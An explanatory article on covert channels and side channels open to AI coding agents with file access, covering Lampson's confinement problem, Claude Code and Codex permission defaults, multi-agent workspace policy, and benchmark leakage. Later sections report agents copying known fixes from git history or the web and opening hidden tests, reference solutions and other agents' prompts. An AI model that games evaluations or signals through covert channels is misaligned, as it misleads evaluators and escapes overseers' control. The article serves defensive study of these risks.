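# Covert channels and side channels open to AI agents with ordinary file access

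## What a covert channel is and what an agent can do with files

A covert channel is a way for a program to pass information to a person or program that the system's rules forbid it to inform. It usually relies on something that wasn't built for communication, such as the size of a file or the free space on a disk. Computer scientists have studied covert channels since 1973, at first on shared machines and later on military systems that held data at several classification levels. The same questions now arise for AI agents, which are language models that work on tasks by calling tools. The software that runs the model, supplies the tools and enforces the permissions is called the agent's harness. An agent that can read and write files can change things that other people and programs see, and it can learn things from files that nobody meant to tell it.

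### What an agent can do with files, and who may notice

An agent with ordinary file access can list directories and read, create, rename and delete files, and its activity leaves log entries. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) compared six major harnesses for coding agents in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. Each harness provides built-in tools for common file operations, plus a shell for running any other program. The agents work on the user's machine with the user's privileges, and a single session may include hundreds of file operations and commands.

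File access exposes both a file's contents and the metadata the operating system keeps about it, such as its name, size, timestamps and permissions. Anthropic's *Memory tool* lets the company's Claude models keep a directory of notes between conversations, and its documentation specifies that a directory listing shows names and sizes. An agent can therefore learn that a file exists, and roughly how long it is, without opening it. An agent can also learn from failed operations. In Anthropic's reference version, trying to create a file produces an error if a file of that name already exists, so the error reveals the existing file.

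The log is another file the agent affects. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined three command-line coding agents and noted that the agent's own process writes the transcript of each session to files that the agent's tools can modify.

Another agent may be the one to notice any of this. Anthropic described a project in which several Claude agents worked in parallel on one codebase. An agent claimed a task by writing a text file into a directory of current tasks, so that no two agents would work on the same problem. Other agents could tell from the file's existence that the task was taken, and this communication was authorised. Anthropic's Claude Code product also offers agent teams, whose members share a task list and write to each other directly.

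A later run of the same agent is also a receiver. Anthropic's software instructs a model with the memory tool to check its notes before doing anything else, so whatever one session wrote there can reach the next. Receivers can also be people who see the files, such as the user who reviews the work, a colleague with access to the same directory, or an administrator who reads the logs. Outsiders see whatever leaves the machine, for instance through a public code repository. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing their file access between February 2024 and March 2026. Among the 207 that involved confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack, 17% concerned leaked secrets such as access keys and login credentials. That figure covers leaks by any route, including plain copying, so it is not a rate for covert channels.

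### Lampson's confinement problem

Butler Lampson, then at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, set out the underlying problem in three pages. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer who hands data to a service, that is, to a program that someone else owns. The service needs the data to do its work. The customer wants to be sure that it will not pass them to its owner. If the service does its work badly, the customer at least has the wrong results as evidence; if it leaks, there will generally be no sign that anything happened. Lampson called the task of constraining the service so that it cannot leak the confinement problem, and he listed the ways out that he could think of:

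- A service that keeps memory between calls can collect data and hand them over when its owner next calls it.
- It can write the data into a permanent file in its owner's directory.
- It can put them in a temporary file that the owner may read before the work ends and the file disappears. Lampson thought that no system could reasonably forbid a program to create temporary files.
- It can send a message to one of its owner's programs through the system's ordinary facility for messages.
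- It can hide information in the bill, since the owner must get a copy. A strict format for bills reduces what they can carry to a few bits or tens of bits, though not easily to zero.
- It can exploit file locks. Some systems refuse to let one program write a file while another is reading it, and the refusal informs the would-be writer that a reader is there. A service with nothing more than permission to read can leak in this way.
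- It can affect the load on the system. A program that computes heavily or makes heavy use of the disk slows its neighbours, and they can observe the slowdown. Lampson expected this path to be noisy and perhaps very slow, but he noted that suitable coding could make it reliable as long as the effect was not zero.

Several of these are ordinary features of a coding agent. Li and colleagues list files, notes that outlive the session, and sub-agents that report back to the agent that started them. Lampson's customer feared a service whose owner had designed it to leak, whereas people install agents expecting them to cooperate. With an agent, a leak may start with a mistake or with instructions an attacker planted in a document.

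Lampson then asked what would confine a program. The program must first be memoryless, meaning that it can carry nothing over from one call to the next. His first rule, total isolation, says that a confined program makes no calls on any other program. For a memoryless program, this rule is sufficient.

He considered this rule quite impractical because it forbids even requests to the supervisor, the part of the system that manages files and hardware, now called the operating system. The file-lock leak shows that an innocent-looking request to open a file can carry information. The load leak shows that implicit calls on the supervisor can carry it too. A program makes these calls whenever it uses the disk, needs more memory or takes its turn on the processor, so total isolation would have to forbid all of these.

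His second rule, transitivity, is more permissive. A confined program may call another program if the customer trusts that program or if the same confinement applies to it. Nobody can confine the supervisor, so the customer has to trust it. To make it trustworthy, its designers must list every channel through it and block each one. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method would find them all in even a moderately complex system. Later engineers developed aids such as the shared resource matrix, a table of which operations read or modify each shared attribute. Lampson regarded blocking a known storage path as fairly straightforward. He proposed that the system handle the file lock by making a copy for the confined reader as soon as another program wants to write. The writer then proceeds without learning that anyone was reading.

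Lampson gave two further rules for the bill and the system load. Masking means that the customer determines everything the confined program puts into these channels. Customers would then write their own bills, as Lampson observed they do in industrial purchasing, where the buyer computes the price from published terms and the seller may refuse the order. Enforcement means that the supervisor makes the program's actual behaviour match what the customer specified, if necessary by slowing the program down or adding disk accesses that serve no other purpose.

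Enforcement can take a lot of resources, so Lampson offered a less demanding option for customers who can accept some leakage, which is to bound the channel's capacity. Capacity is the highest rate, in bits per second, at which the channel can carry information without error.

Li and colleagues describe the common practice of running an agent in a container or virtual machine as the confinement problem applied to agents. Two of Lampson's rules for confinement show why this is difficult. A confined program must be memoryless, but an agent with a notes directory is designed to keep information. Transitivity, which requires any untrusted program that a confined program calls to be confined too, is also hard to satisfy. In tests by Li and colleagues, a restriction on the file tool did not apply to programs the agent started through the shell, because the check was in the tool and did not cover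 the whole process. Zhong and colleagues traced 77 of their 290 reports to the same gap. The boundary has to hold for every program the agent can start, so in practice the operating system or a sandbox around the agent has to enforce it.

*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the fallback to agents. It proposes an operating system in which a gateway pads the size of everything that leaves and controls its pace, to reduce how much covert channels can carry. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) argues on theoretical grounds that limiting leakage does not necessarily limit harm. If sender and receiver can both work out which fact would do the most damage, a single bit may be enough to disclose it. The paper accepts that ordinary capacity limits still protect the customer when the damage would come from leaking a long record rather than one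 fact.

### Telling the terms apart

Lampson used "covert channel" more narrowly than people do today. He sorted leaks into storage, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, meaning only those "not intended for information transfer at all", such as the system load. Millen, in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, notes that the term now also covers leaks through storage, while specialists treat the misuse of legitimate channels as a separate subject called information hiding.

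The fullest official treatment is *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, which the US National Computer Security Center published twenty years after Lampson's note. Its primary author, Gligor (1993), wrote it for designers and evaluators of secure operating systems and collected five competing definitions. Kemmerer's 1983 definition, that covert channels use "entities not normally viewed as data objects" to move information, fits file metadata well. Gligor preferred Tsai's 1990 definition, which is based on the security policy, the rules about which parties may send information to which others. Let M be a model of the policy and I(M) its implementation in a real operating system. Communication between two parties in I(M) is covert if and only if M forbids any communication between the corresponding parties.

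Under this definition, whether a channel is covert depends on the rules as well as the mechanism. The task files of Anthropic's parallel agents are authorised signals because the developer wanted the agents to coordinate. If the rules had required two of those agents to work without knowing about each other, the same files would have been a covert channel between them.

The current glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a *covert channel* as one that lets "two cooperating entities" transfer information against the security policy without exceeding their access authorisations. Permission checks alone do not catch covert channels because each party does only what its permissions allow.

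An example shows how covert channels differ from related concepts. Suppose a company's agent prepares papers for a confidential merger in a workspace, the directory tree the company has given it access to. An outside contractor may list the files in the workspace but may not open the merger files, and company policy forbids the contractor from learning anything about the deal.

If the agent picks a file name to tell the contractor that the deal is going ahead, the name is a covert channel. The agent may name files and the contractor may list them, but the policy forbids passing this information between them.

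Now suppose the agent names its files only for convenience, and the contractor notices that one called "closing checklist" has appeared and grows every day. This is a side channel, because information reaches an observer although nobody is trying to send it. A directory listing may look much the same whether or not the agent meant to send information, and someone who reviews it afterwards may be unable to tell. That may not matter for closing the path, since a contractor who can no longer list the directory learns nothing from it in either case.

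Steganography means hiding a message inside content that looks ordinary. The agent would be using it if it also wrote a weekly progress note that the contractor was supposed to read, and hid news of the merger in it. Millen distinguishes covert channels from information hiding by whether the parties are allowed to communicate. Parties to a covert channel may not communicate at all, whereas in information hiding they may communicate about certain subjects, and they hide the forbidden information in those permitted messages. Lampson's bill is an example of information hiding.

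Exfiltration is the unauthorised movement of data to a party outside the system, by any means; OpenSSF's *Exfiltration* (2025) glossary entry takes a similar definition from NIST. If the agent uploaded the merger papers to a stranger's server, that would be exfiltration even though the channel was not covert. A covert channel between two employees on the same machine need not involve exfiltration, because the information never leaves the system.

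### Storage channels and timing channels

Engineers usually divide covert channels into two types. In a storage channel, one party changes some stored state and another observes it. In a timing channel, one party conveys information by when something happens or how long it takes.

A covert storage channel can use stored state other than a file's contents. NIST's *covert storage channel* entry covers indirect as well as direct writing and reading. Gligor gives the example of a secret directory inside an unclassified one, on a system that holds data of several classifications. UNIX does not let anyone remove a directory that still contains files, so a user without clearance who tries to remove the secret directory learns whether it is empty, even though he is not allowed to look inside. Multics, an older operating system, did not have this channel because it let users remove a directory together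 with everything in it. Changing UNIX to do the same would have risked breaking existing programs that relied on the refusal.

Timing channels often come from shared hardware. When two programs take turns on one processor, how long one waits depends on how much the other is doing. Gligor treats such channels as more fundamental than the one in the directory example. Designers can in principle remove the directory channel by specifying the operation differently, but programs that share a processor will affect each other's timing under any specification.

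Even so, Gligor writes that in theory "no fundamental distinction" separates the two types. Every timing channel uses some stored state, if only for a moment, because one party has to change something that the other can sense. Sender and receiver also need a way to know when the next piece of information is ready. The channel counts as a timing channel if they use a clock for this, and as a storage channel if they use a further piece of stored state. Swapping one method for the other changes the channel's type, even though the shared resource stays the same. Gligor kept the distinction only for consistency with the US government's evaluation criteria, and Millen jokes that specialists never worked out the difference. A file's modification time has features of both types, since the system stores it like any other attribute but it records when something happened.

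### From a puzzle to an engineering requirement

Multilevel secure systems hold data of several classifications and must stop information from flowing from higher levels to lower ones. Covert channels became an engineering problem in these systems because correct access rules proved insufficient. Millen had just proved that an experimental kernel satisfied the standard formal model of such rules when its designer explained that a high-level process could still signal to a lower one by using up the disk quota. The US Department of Defense therefore required developers seeking the higher ratings under its evaluation criteria, classes B2 to A1, to search for covert channels, estimate how fast each could carry information and document how they dealt with it.

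Higher ratings required more analysis of covert channels. Class B2 required a search for storage channels, B3 added timing channels, and A1 required formal methods. For years it was unclear whether anyone had used such a channel outside a laboratory, partly because the subject was sensitive. Millen recalls that Bob Morris, a former chief scientist of the National Computer Security Center, eventually answered the question at a workshop with "Yes", but Millen mentions no specific case. The analysis is still in NIST's current catalogue of security controls, where it is optional. According to CSF Tools' *SC-31* page, the control calls for a search for covert channels and an estimate of their maximum bandwidth, but it belongs to none of the default baselines, including the one for high-impact systems.

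The criteria distinguish a mandatory policy, which the system enforces and which users and their programs cannot change, from discretionary permissions, which users set for themselves. Under discretionary permissions, a program that runs on a user's behalf can give away that user's files through ordinary requests. Gligor concluded from his definition that it makes no sense to look for covert channels there, because a hostile program doesn't need them. A coding agent with default settings is in much the same position, since Li and colleagues found that whatever the model outputs runs with the user's full authority. Unless something outside the agent's control limits whom it may inform, the agent can pass on a file by copying it.

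## Deciding who may read what an agent writes

A review of an agent's file access starts with a written policy on who may learn what from whom. Without one, nobody can tell a leak from ordinary work. Whether covert channels are worth looking for also depends on the policy, since a hostile program doesn't need them where users set their own permissions. According to Gligor, the only general way to restrict such a program is a policy that the system itself enforces. He still considers user-set permissions useful where users can assume that no hostile software is running. That assumption is harder to make for an agent that reads web pages or strangers' documents, because text planted in them may steer it.

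People may not need covert channels either. Proctor and Neumann (1992), in *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, considered covert channels tolerable on a system where every user is cleared for all the data, since a malicious user can read the files directly.

Suppose an agent writes a report into a folder that a contractor can open. If the contractor is allowed to read the report, its name and size reveal little beyond its contents. If policy forbids him to read it but the folder's permissions let him, the administrator has to correct the permissions first. The report's name, size and timestamps become a concern once he can no longer open it but can still see it in a listing.

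### The same folder under two policies

Gligor compares two policies for the same pair of programs. A separation policy forbids any flow of information between them. A multilevel policy permits a message if the receiver's level is at least as high as the sender's, so information may flow up but not down. The same operating system may have fewer covert channels under the multilevel policy, because that policy authorises some of the paths that separation forbids.

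Suppose one agent drafts press releases, another prepares confidential accounts, and the accounts agent can list the press agent's folder. The listing is harmless under a one-way policy that places the accounts at the higher level, because the accounts agent may read the drafts themselves, but it is a leak under a separation policy. If the press agent could instead list the accounts agent's folder, that would be a leak under both policies.

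Proctor and Neumann allow for compartments, so there can be two levels where neither is higher than the other. Two agents that work for rival clients are in this position, and the policy has to keep them separate.

Some channels, such as those from a shared processor, exist under any policy. But the policy determines which flows are permitted, and Gligor warns that an automated search that ignores it will report permitted flows as violations.

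### Forbidden input

Secrecy rules limit where information may go, whereas integrity rules limit where it may come from so that unreliable input cannot influence something important. Gligor considers covert-channel analysis equally important for both. Proctor and Neumann describe integrity levels as the mirror image of secrecy levels, since integrity rules forbid information flow from low to high.

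Gligor's example is an accounts-payable program that prints cheques. A trusted user runs it at a high integrity level, but it contains unverified code. A hostile component could send a permitted message to a process at a lower level and then take instructions from that process through a covert channel. An untrusted user would then control which cheques the company issues, even though no secret had leaked.

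That attack needs a hostile component on the receiving side. An attack on an agent may not need one, because the agent reads ordinary text and may act on it. An attacker can also influence the agent through its settings. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*, a 2026 guide to isolating Claude Code, warns that a session with write access to Claude Code's configuration files can leave behind settings that take effect outside the sandbox at the next launch. An administrator who thought only about secrecy could miss this flow, because the settings need not contain anything confidential.

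### What Claude Code and Codex permit by default

Where nobody has written a policy, the product's defaults apply. Two leading coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, have different defaults.

In late 2026, Claude Code's tools for reading and searching files don't need the user's approval inside the working directory. According to Anthropic, they do need it to read paths outside that directory. The editing tools need approval in Manual mode. However, sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans start in auto mode, where a classifier decides most of these requests instead of the user.

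Claude Code also runs certain shell commands without a permission prompt because they only read data. Anthropic's published list includes `ls`, `stat` and `du`, which report file names, timestamps and sizes, so an agent can inspect this metadata without anyone's approval.

Claude Code has a sandbox, in which the operating system restricts the agent's shell commands, but as of late 2026 it is still off by default. When a user turns it on, commands can write only to the working directory, the user's temporary directory, and any directories the user has added. But by default they can read the entire computer except certain denied directories, according to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, from earlier in 2026. By late 2026 Anthropic also offered a setting that stops sandboxed commands from reading home directories and mounted volumes, except for the working directories.

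Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. Its file tools follow separate permission rules, so blocking a folder in the sandbox doesn't stop the file-reading tool from opening it. A permission rule against reading a folder applies to the file tools and the shell commands that Claude Code recognises, but not to a script that opens the files itself. An administrator therefore has to set both controls, or run all of Claude Code inside a container or virtual machine. On 30 October, Anthropic (2026) added a setting that makes the file tools refuse to write to any path outside the working directories, whatever the permission mode.

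Codex runs in a sandbox by default. As of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, commands on the user's machine can write only within the active workspace, and the agent must ask before it edits anything elsewhere. Codex recommends read-only access for folders without version control. Inside a writable workspace, the directories that hold the version history and Codex's project settings stay read-only, so a session cannot change those settings for the next one. The workspace also includes temporary directories such as `/tmp`, so two Codex agents with separate project folders on one machine can still share a writable directory.

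OpenAI's *Permissions* describes profiles that give finer control by assigning read, write or deny to each path. Profiles were a beta feature in 2026. Read access includes listing directories, so it exposes file names as well as contents.

Whether any of these rules is a mandatory policy depends on who can change it. According to the University of Vermont's *Claude Code permissions sandboxing*, updated in August 2026, users cannot override a deny rule an administrator has set centrally, but they can widen the sandbox's read rules. Anthropic also provides a setting that allows only the administrator's exceptions to those read rules. Codex administrators can limit which profiles users may select.

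OpenAI restricts its own use of Codex similarly. The configuration in *Running Codex safely* permits only the read-only and workspace-write modes. It also makes the user's whole development directory writable, so an agent working on one project can change files in any other project there.

### What passes between sessions and between agents

Separate project folders are not enough if the product keeps notes somewhere else. Anthropic's documentation from late 2026 describes two kinds of memory in Claude Code. People write instruction files, which teams can share through version control and the agent reads at the start of every session. The agent also writes notes for itself through a feature called auto memory, which is on by default in local sessions. Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the notes' index, whichever is shorter, at the start of every new conversation. Claude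 Code deletes old session transcripts after a set period, but the notes stay until the user or the agent removes them.

Developers can give parallel agents separate working copies of a repository, known as worktrees, to keep their changes apart. But all working copies of a repository on one machine share a single notes directory, so what one agent records about its task can reach another agent's next session. Subagents, the helpers that an agent starts, are usually better separated. Most don't receive the main conversation's notes, and any memory of their own is stored in a separate directory.

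Codex can also turn past sessions into memory files in the user's home directory, though OpenAI's *Memories* (2026) lists the feature as off by default. Separate settings control whether a session may use existing memories and whether it may contribute to new ones, so a user can let a session with confidential files draw on earlier notes without adding to them. A third setting, in effect an integrity rule, keeps sessions that used web search or other outside sources out of memory, so that text from those sources doesn't reach later sessions by this route.

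Claude Code's agent teams, which are experimental and off by default in 2026, also communicate through files. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, each agent's mailbox is a file in the user's home directory, and file locks prevent two agents from claiming the same task. When the session ends, Claude Code removes the team's configuration but leaves the task list on disk so that a resumed session can use it.

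Programs outside the team may be able to read files like these. A Codex feature builds memories from captures of the user's screen, and OpenAI warns in *Chronicle* that other programs on the computer can open both the captures and the memories.

### What separation costs

The strictest arrangement that Proctor and Neumann discuss gives each level its own hardware, with no connection between levels. It has no covert channels, but people have to retype data or carry storage media from one level to another. Proctor and Neumann warn that complicated procedures could make accidental leaks frequent.

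Giving each agent its own workspace is a milder restriction. The agents cannot build on each other's drafts, so they may repeat work, and somebody has to move finished results between them. With current products, the administrator also has to separate the temporary directories and memory files. A dedicated virtual machine gives the strongest separation of the options Anthropic compares, but it takes a lot of effort to set up.

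Shared read-only inputs have fewer drawbacks. Several agents can read one specification that none of them can change, so its contents can pass information from the owner to the agents but not between agents. Only the owner can correct mistakes or make other updates. As Lampson's file lock showed, reading can be visible to others, so even this arrangement may need further checking.

A shared writable area suits agents that are supposed to cooperate, because they can divide the work and check each other's results without a person in between. Any agent can then pass information to any other, including planted instructions it has picked up. This arrangement fits a policy that lets each agent know and act on whatever the others know, and under that policy there is no reason to look for covert channels between them.

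The user faces the same choice with the agent's memory. Every later session can read what earlier ones left there. Clearing the memory after each session closes that route, but the user then has to repeat old corrections and the agent has to relearn how the project works. A compromise is to keep a separate memory for each client or project and delete it when the confidential work ends.

### Two agents and a reviewer

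Suppose the accounts agent and the press agent now work under a reviewer, an employee who checks what both produce. The accounts agent reads unpublished sales figures and prepares the quarterly results. The press agent reads news sites and public forums and drafts press releases. Information could flow from each of the three to each of the other two, so there are six flows to allow or forbid.

| From | To | Decision | Reason |
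|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts agent | Press agent | Forbidden | Unpublished figures could appear in a press release |
| Press agent | Accounts agent | Forbidden | Instructions planted on a public page could distort the results |
| Accounts agent | Reviewer | Permitted | The reviewer may see the figures and has to check them |
| Press agent | Reviewer | Permitted | The reviewer has to check the drafts |
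| Reviewer | Accounts agent | Permitted, in the reviewer's own words | The company trusts the reviewer's corrections, but text copied from a press draft could carry planted instructions |
| Reviewer | Press agent | Permitted for approved figures and comments on drafts | The reviewer has also seen figures that must stay secret |

The secrecy rule only allows information to flow from the press agent, whose sources are public, to the accounts agent. Integrity requires the opposite, because the company's own figures are reliable and the press agent's sources may not be. Enforcing both rules means separating the agents completely, so the accounts agent can no longer have access to the press agent's folder, which was harmless under the one-way policy.

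If both agents ran Claude Code in worktrees of one repository, under one user account and with default settings, they could break both prohibitions through their shared notes directory, without any covert channel. The administrator therefore gives each agent its own virtual machine, with its own memory and temporary files. Each agent writes its results to a folder that only that agent and the reviewer can open. The press agent also gets a read-only folder, where the reviewer places figures approved for publication.

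The press agent cannot start on the quarterly results until the reviewer releases them. The accounts agent cannot check a draft against its figures, so the reviewer has to do that by hand. The reviewer's notes to the press agent also need care, because they could contain a hidden secret. Since the notes travel by an authorised route, this would be what Millen calls information hiding, and separating the workspaces wouldn't stop it.

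Anyone looking for covert channels can then concentrate on the two forbidden flows between the agents. The size of the accounts agent's files matters if the press agent can observe it, but not if only the reviewer can, because the reviewer may open the files.

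## Removing information the agent was not meant to see

An agent can also learn more from files than its administrator intended. A folder may still hold an old draft, another agent's instructions or the answer to the exercise the agent is working on. Such an accidental leak is a side channel. The best measurements of these leaks come from coding benchmarks, because their designers know exactly what they wanted to keep from the agent and can run the same tasks with and without that information.

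### How a repository can contain the answer

SWE-bench is a widely used benchmark that gives an agent a real software project and a description of a bug that its developers have already fixed. The agent writes its own fix, and the benchmark checks it with hidden tests from the developers' fix. To prepare a task, benchmark builders usually copy the whole repository and set it back to the version just before the developers' fix.

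Resetting a repository to an earlier version doesn't delete the later ones. Git, the version-control program that stores the project's history, saves each version as a commit, which is a snapshot of all the files. Branches and tags are names that point to commits. Gui (2026) explains in *Coding or Cheating?* that moving or deleting these names leaves the commits in storage until a clean-up removes them. An agent that reads the history can therefore find the developers' fix and their message describing it.

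*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) traces the leak back to SWE-bench, where a user reported it in 2025. *Maco-RL* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, reports that agents exploited leaks of this kind in SWE-bench Verified, the subset that people had screened for quality. In a SWE-bench task on the web framework Django, an agent found the fix in the history and changed the function to match.

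SWE-bench's maintainers had already written code to remove the later history, but it missed some. They have since removed the rest from their task images, the ready-made copies that users download. A repair like this doesn't change copies that people have already downloaded. Jain notes in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that Cursor, the coding-tool company that published his audit, had been using images from before the repair.

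OpenAI concluded that SWE-bench Verified had fundamental design and contamination problems, and encouraged developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, whose tasks are longer and more realistic. A user had already reported in 2025 that the history was exposed in SWE-Bench Pro too, and there was another report in 2026. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the original setup returned each repository to the earlier commit without removing anything. The center hid the history in its own tests, but warned that images in a public registry might still contain it.

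### How much the leaked history raised scores

Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues at Amazon Web Services (2026) measured the effect on SWE-Bench Pro in *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories*. They tested 17 models on the original task images and on copies without the later commits. The working files were the same in both, and the agents had no internet access, so any difference beyond chance comes from the stored history. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each of six of the models solved.

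| Model | Original images | Later history removed | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder Next | 57.75 | 43.39 | −14.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.45 | 50.58 | −6.87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.67 | 50.01 | −3.66 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.90 | 56.58 | −3.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.58 | 53.70 | −0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.00 | 54.50 | +0.50 |

Scores for 13 of the 17 models changed by less than two points. The confidence intervals on the original scores are about 1.6 points either way, so most of these changes could be due to chance.

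The leak mainly helped models that consult a project's history. Gupta and colleagues confirmed this by telling four Qwen models to check each file's history before editing it, which is ordinary advice for a programmer. With that instruction and the original images, Qwen3.6 27B solved 66.81% of the tasks, compared with 49.68% with its usual prompt and the cleaned images.

They also counted the tasks that a model solved after displaying the exact commit with the fix. GPT-5.4 did this on 5.33% of all tasks but lost only 3.32 points, so it could probably have solved some of them without help. Opus 4.6 did it on 4.67% of tasks and lost more points than that. The count is a lower bound, because an agent can also learn the fix from a neighbouring commit or a comparison between branches.

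Cursor's audit found far more copying, but most of it did not involve local files. An auditing agent read 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum effort setting, without knowing which had passed. It judged that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the known fix. Across all runs, Opus had found the fix on the public web in 57% and taken it from the repository's history in 9%. When Cursor blocked both routes at once, Opus's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, from 74.7% to 54.0%. Because both routes were blocked together, these drops cannot be attributed to files alone.

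An agent that retrieves a fix doesn't always need it. By the auditor's count, Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix in roughly 55% of all tasks, yet its score fell by only 14 points. Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model had copied the official solution from GitHub on 351 tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them.

The two audits disagree on Opus 4.6. Jain reports a drop of less than one point on SWE-Bench Pro with both routes sealed, whereas Gupta and colleagues found a drop of 6.87 points from sealing the history alone. The two teams used different harnesses and prompts, and Jain notes that prompts affect how often agents look for the answer. For example, telling a model to keep working without stopping increased the attempts. A measurement of this leak therefore applies only to the model and setup tested.

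### What agents read in a team's files

Teams of agents leave behind more material than a single agent does. In *When Agents Coordinate*, Destefanis and Aste (2026) analysed 1,902 runs of Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, using teams of up to eight agents in the main experiments and up to sixteen in an extension. They recorded each message and each use of the file tools, with its time and size, and represented each run as a network with agents and files as nodes.

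They used two kinds of programming task. In one, they split a function's specification among the agents, who had to piece it together. In the other, each agent built one or more consecutive steps of a processing chain, and the team had to agree on how the steps fitted together.

A direct message reaches one agent, but any number of agents can read a file, in any order, even after the session that wrote it has ended. On the split specification, requiring eight-agent teams to coordinate through files cut the number of tokens they generated by about 42% compared with letting them choose how to coordinate. The same rule raised the number by about 10% on the chain, where the agents were already passing work along in files.

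Naming one agent as coordinator did not create a communication hub around it or reliably improve success. The number of messages at first grew almost with the square of the team's size, mostly because the agents were introducing themselves to each other. On the longest chain, this growth stopped between eight and sixteen agents as the teams switched to broadcasts.

Destefanis and Aste then discovered that the agents had been reading files outside their workspace. The hidden tests and the reference solution were in neighbouring directories, and a file describing the run listed their locations. Agents opened the tests in 234 runs and the solution in 77. They opened another agent's private prompt in 129 runs, the shared message log in 52, and files from a different run in 18. These are undercounts, because the records did not include files read through the shell. The agents were not prompted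 to read these files or forbidden to, and they openly reported what they found.

To see whether this would continue with nothing to gain, the researchers ran another 244 teams in a sealed setup. They moved the sensitive files and left decoys under the old names. The decoys for the tests and prompts held only a marked placeholder. The decoy for the file describing the run still listed each agent's responsibilities but no longer gave the locations of the tests or the solution. An agent opened the decoy for the hidden tests in 80% of these runs, the decoy for another agent's prompt in 66%, and the decoy for the file describing the run in 61%.

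The 80% figure is much higher than the 12% of runs in the main experiment in which agents opened the real tests. The sealed runs all used eight agents on the split specification, mostly in a version where two agents held contradictory rules, and agents had opened the tests most often under those conditions before. A run also counts if just one of its eight agents opens the decoy, so the rate for an individual agent would be lower.

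Agents can also leave traces outside the workspace that other agents can read. In March 2026, Anthropic reported this on BrowseComp, a benchmark that asks agents to find obscure facts on the web. Some of the agents' search queries had stayed online as permanent web addresses. The earlier agents were only searching, but later agents could learn from these queries what others had been asked and what they had tried. Deleting the workspace after each run would not have removed the queries, because they were on other people's websites.

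### Cleaning a workspace before a run

The teams that found these leaks repaired them in similar ways. Their repairs can be combined into one procedure:

1. Remove the history the agent should not see, including commits that no branch points to any more. Gupta and colleagues removed later commits and kept earlier ones. Cursor replaced the whole history with a single commit and restored the original for scoring. Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LEGO-RL*, likewise hide the history while the agent works and restore it if the tests need it. Uncommitted changes need checking as well. *Avalon-M1* (2026), another paper on training agents, describes a set of tasks that inserted each bug without committing it, so Git could show the agent exactly what had changed.
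2. Remove build leftovers and duplicate copies. In the experiments behind *Maco-RL*, agents copied working code from a build directory and from a parallel source directory. The researchers removed both, along with installed copies of the project. Dan and colleagues delete compiled Python files before grading, after stale ones with unchanged sizes and timestamps made the tests run old code.
3. Keep tests and answers out of the agent's reach until it has finished. The training environments in *Avalon-M1* now copy the hidden tests into a randomly named directory when the agent submits its work, and delete them afterwards. Dan and colleagues apply the agent's changes to a fresh copy of the project and grade that, so nothing the agent altered elsewhere can affect the result.
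4. Check what the tools send back. In *Avalon-M1*, 60 environments returned some form of the reference solution to the model, most often in feedback, error messages or the metadata attached to a tool's result. One listed every hidden test by name after each failed attempt.
5. Test the cleaned workspace. Decoys like those of Destefanis and Aste show whether agents still go to the old locations, and a log shows whether any of them reached a real file. The task must also still work. Dan and colleagues confirmed that the official solution passed every task and that submitting no changes failed every task.

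An installed program can reveal information even if the agent never reads its code. Jain describes a task about a bug in jq, a program for processing data. The task image included a later copy of jq in which the bug was already fixed. When the agent could not reproduce the bug with this copy, it concluded that the developers had already fixed it and went looking for their fix.

Cleaning the workspace is not enough if the agent can read the rest of the computer, as some products allow by default. Searches in Gui's experiment found only a bare container, but he points out that the same searches on a developer's own machine would reach the home directory, other repositories and login credentials. Copies on the web also remain available after the workspace is cleaned. In one check described in *Avalon-M1*, agents in 24 of 66 sessions downloaded the repository or the fix from GitHub after the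 researchers had cleaned the history.

Office documents can leak in the same ways, but the main risk is usually earlier versions. Suppose the reviewer makes a table of approved sales figures for the press agent by deleting rows from the full accounts. The file's revision history, or a backup in the same folder, may still contain the deleted rows. Exporting the approved rows to a new file in an empty folder is safer, because the reviewer then doesn't have to find every old copy of the deleted rows.

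### What cleaning takes away

Programmers have legitimate uses for version history, such as finding out when and why a line of code changed, and Gui counts reading it as ordinary engineering. Cutting the history at the starting commit, as Gupta and colleagues did, keeps the earlier versions available. Cursor's method is simpler to get right but leaves the agent with no past versions. Jain doesn't recommend it for every test, since some are meant to measure how well an agent uses the surroundings of a real codebase.

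Installed packages are a similar case. One of Gui's tasks was to repair a project that would not build, which involved inspecting the installed packages. In the study by Dan and colleagues, some agents that could not download a component made a fake one, which passed the tests in the agent's own environment but failed in the clean copy. An administrator who blocks downloads should therefore supply the components the work requires.

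Keeping agents from seeing each other's material can also make a task harder. In one of Destefanis and Aste's chains, two neighbouring steps each had half of a rounding rule. Teams of two and four agents, in which one agent had both steps, succeeded in nine runs out of ten. With eight agents, the two steps went to different agents and all ten runs failed, even though the teams discussed rounding in every run. If policy requires this separation, someone has to be responsible for what the two sides must agree on.

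### Curiosity, reward-seeking and deception

An agent might open a hidden test file while exploring with no particular aim, loosely out of curiosity. It might be looking for whatever will make its work pass, which researchers call reward-seeking. It might also intend to deceive, for instance by presenting a copied answer as its own work. The studies record what agents did and sometimes the reasoning they wrote down. This evidence can support one explanation over another, but it doesn't show motives directly.

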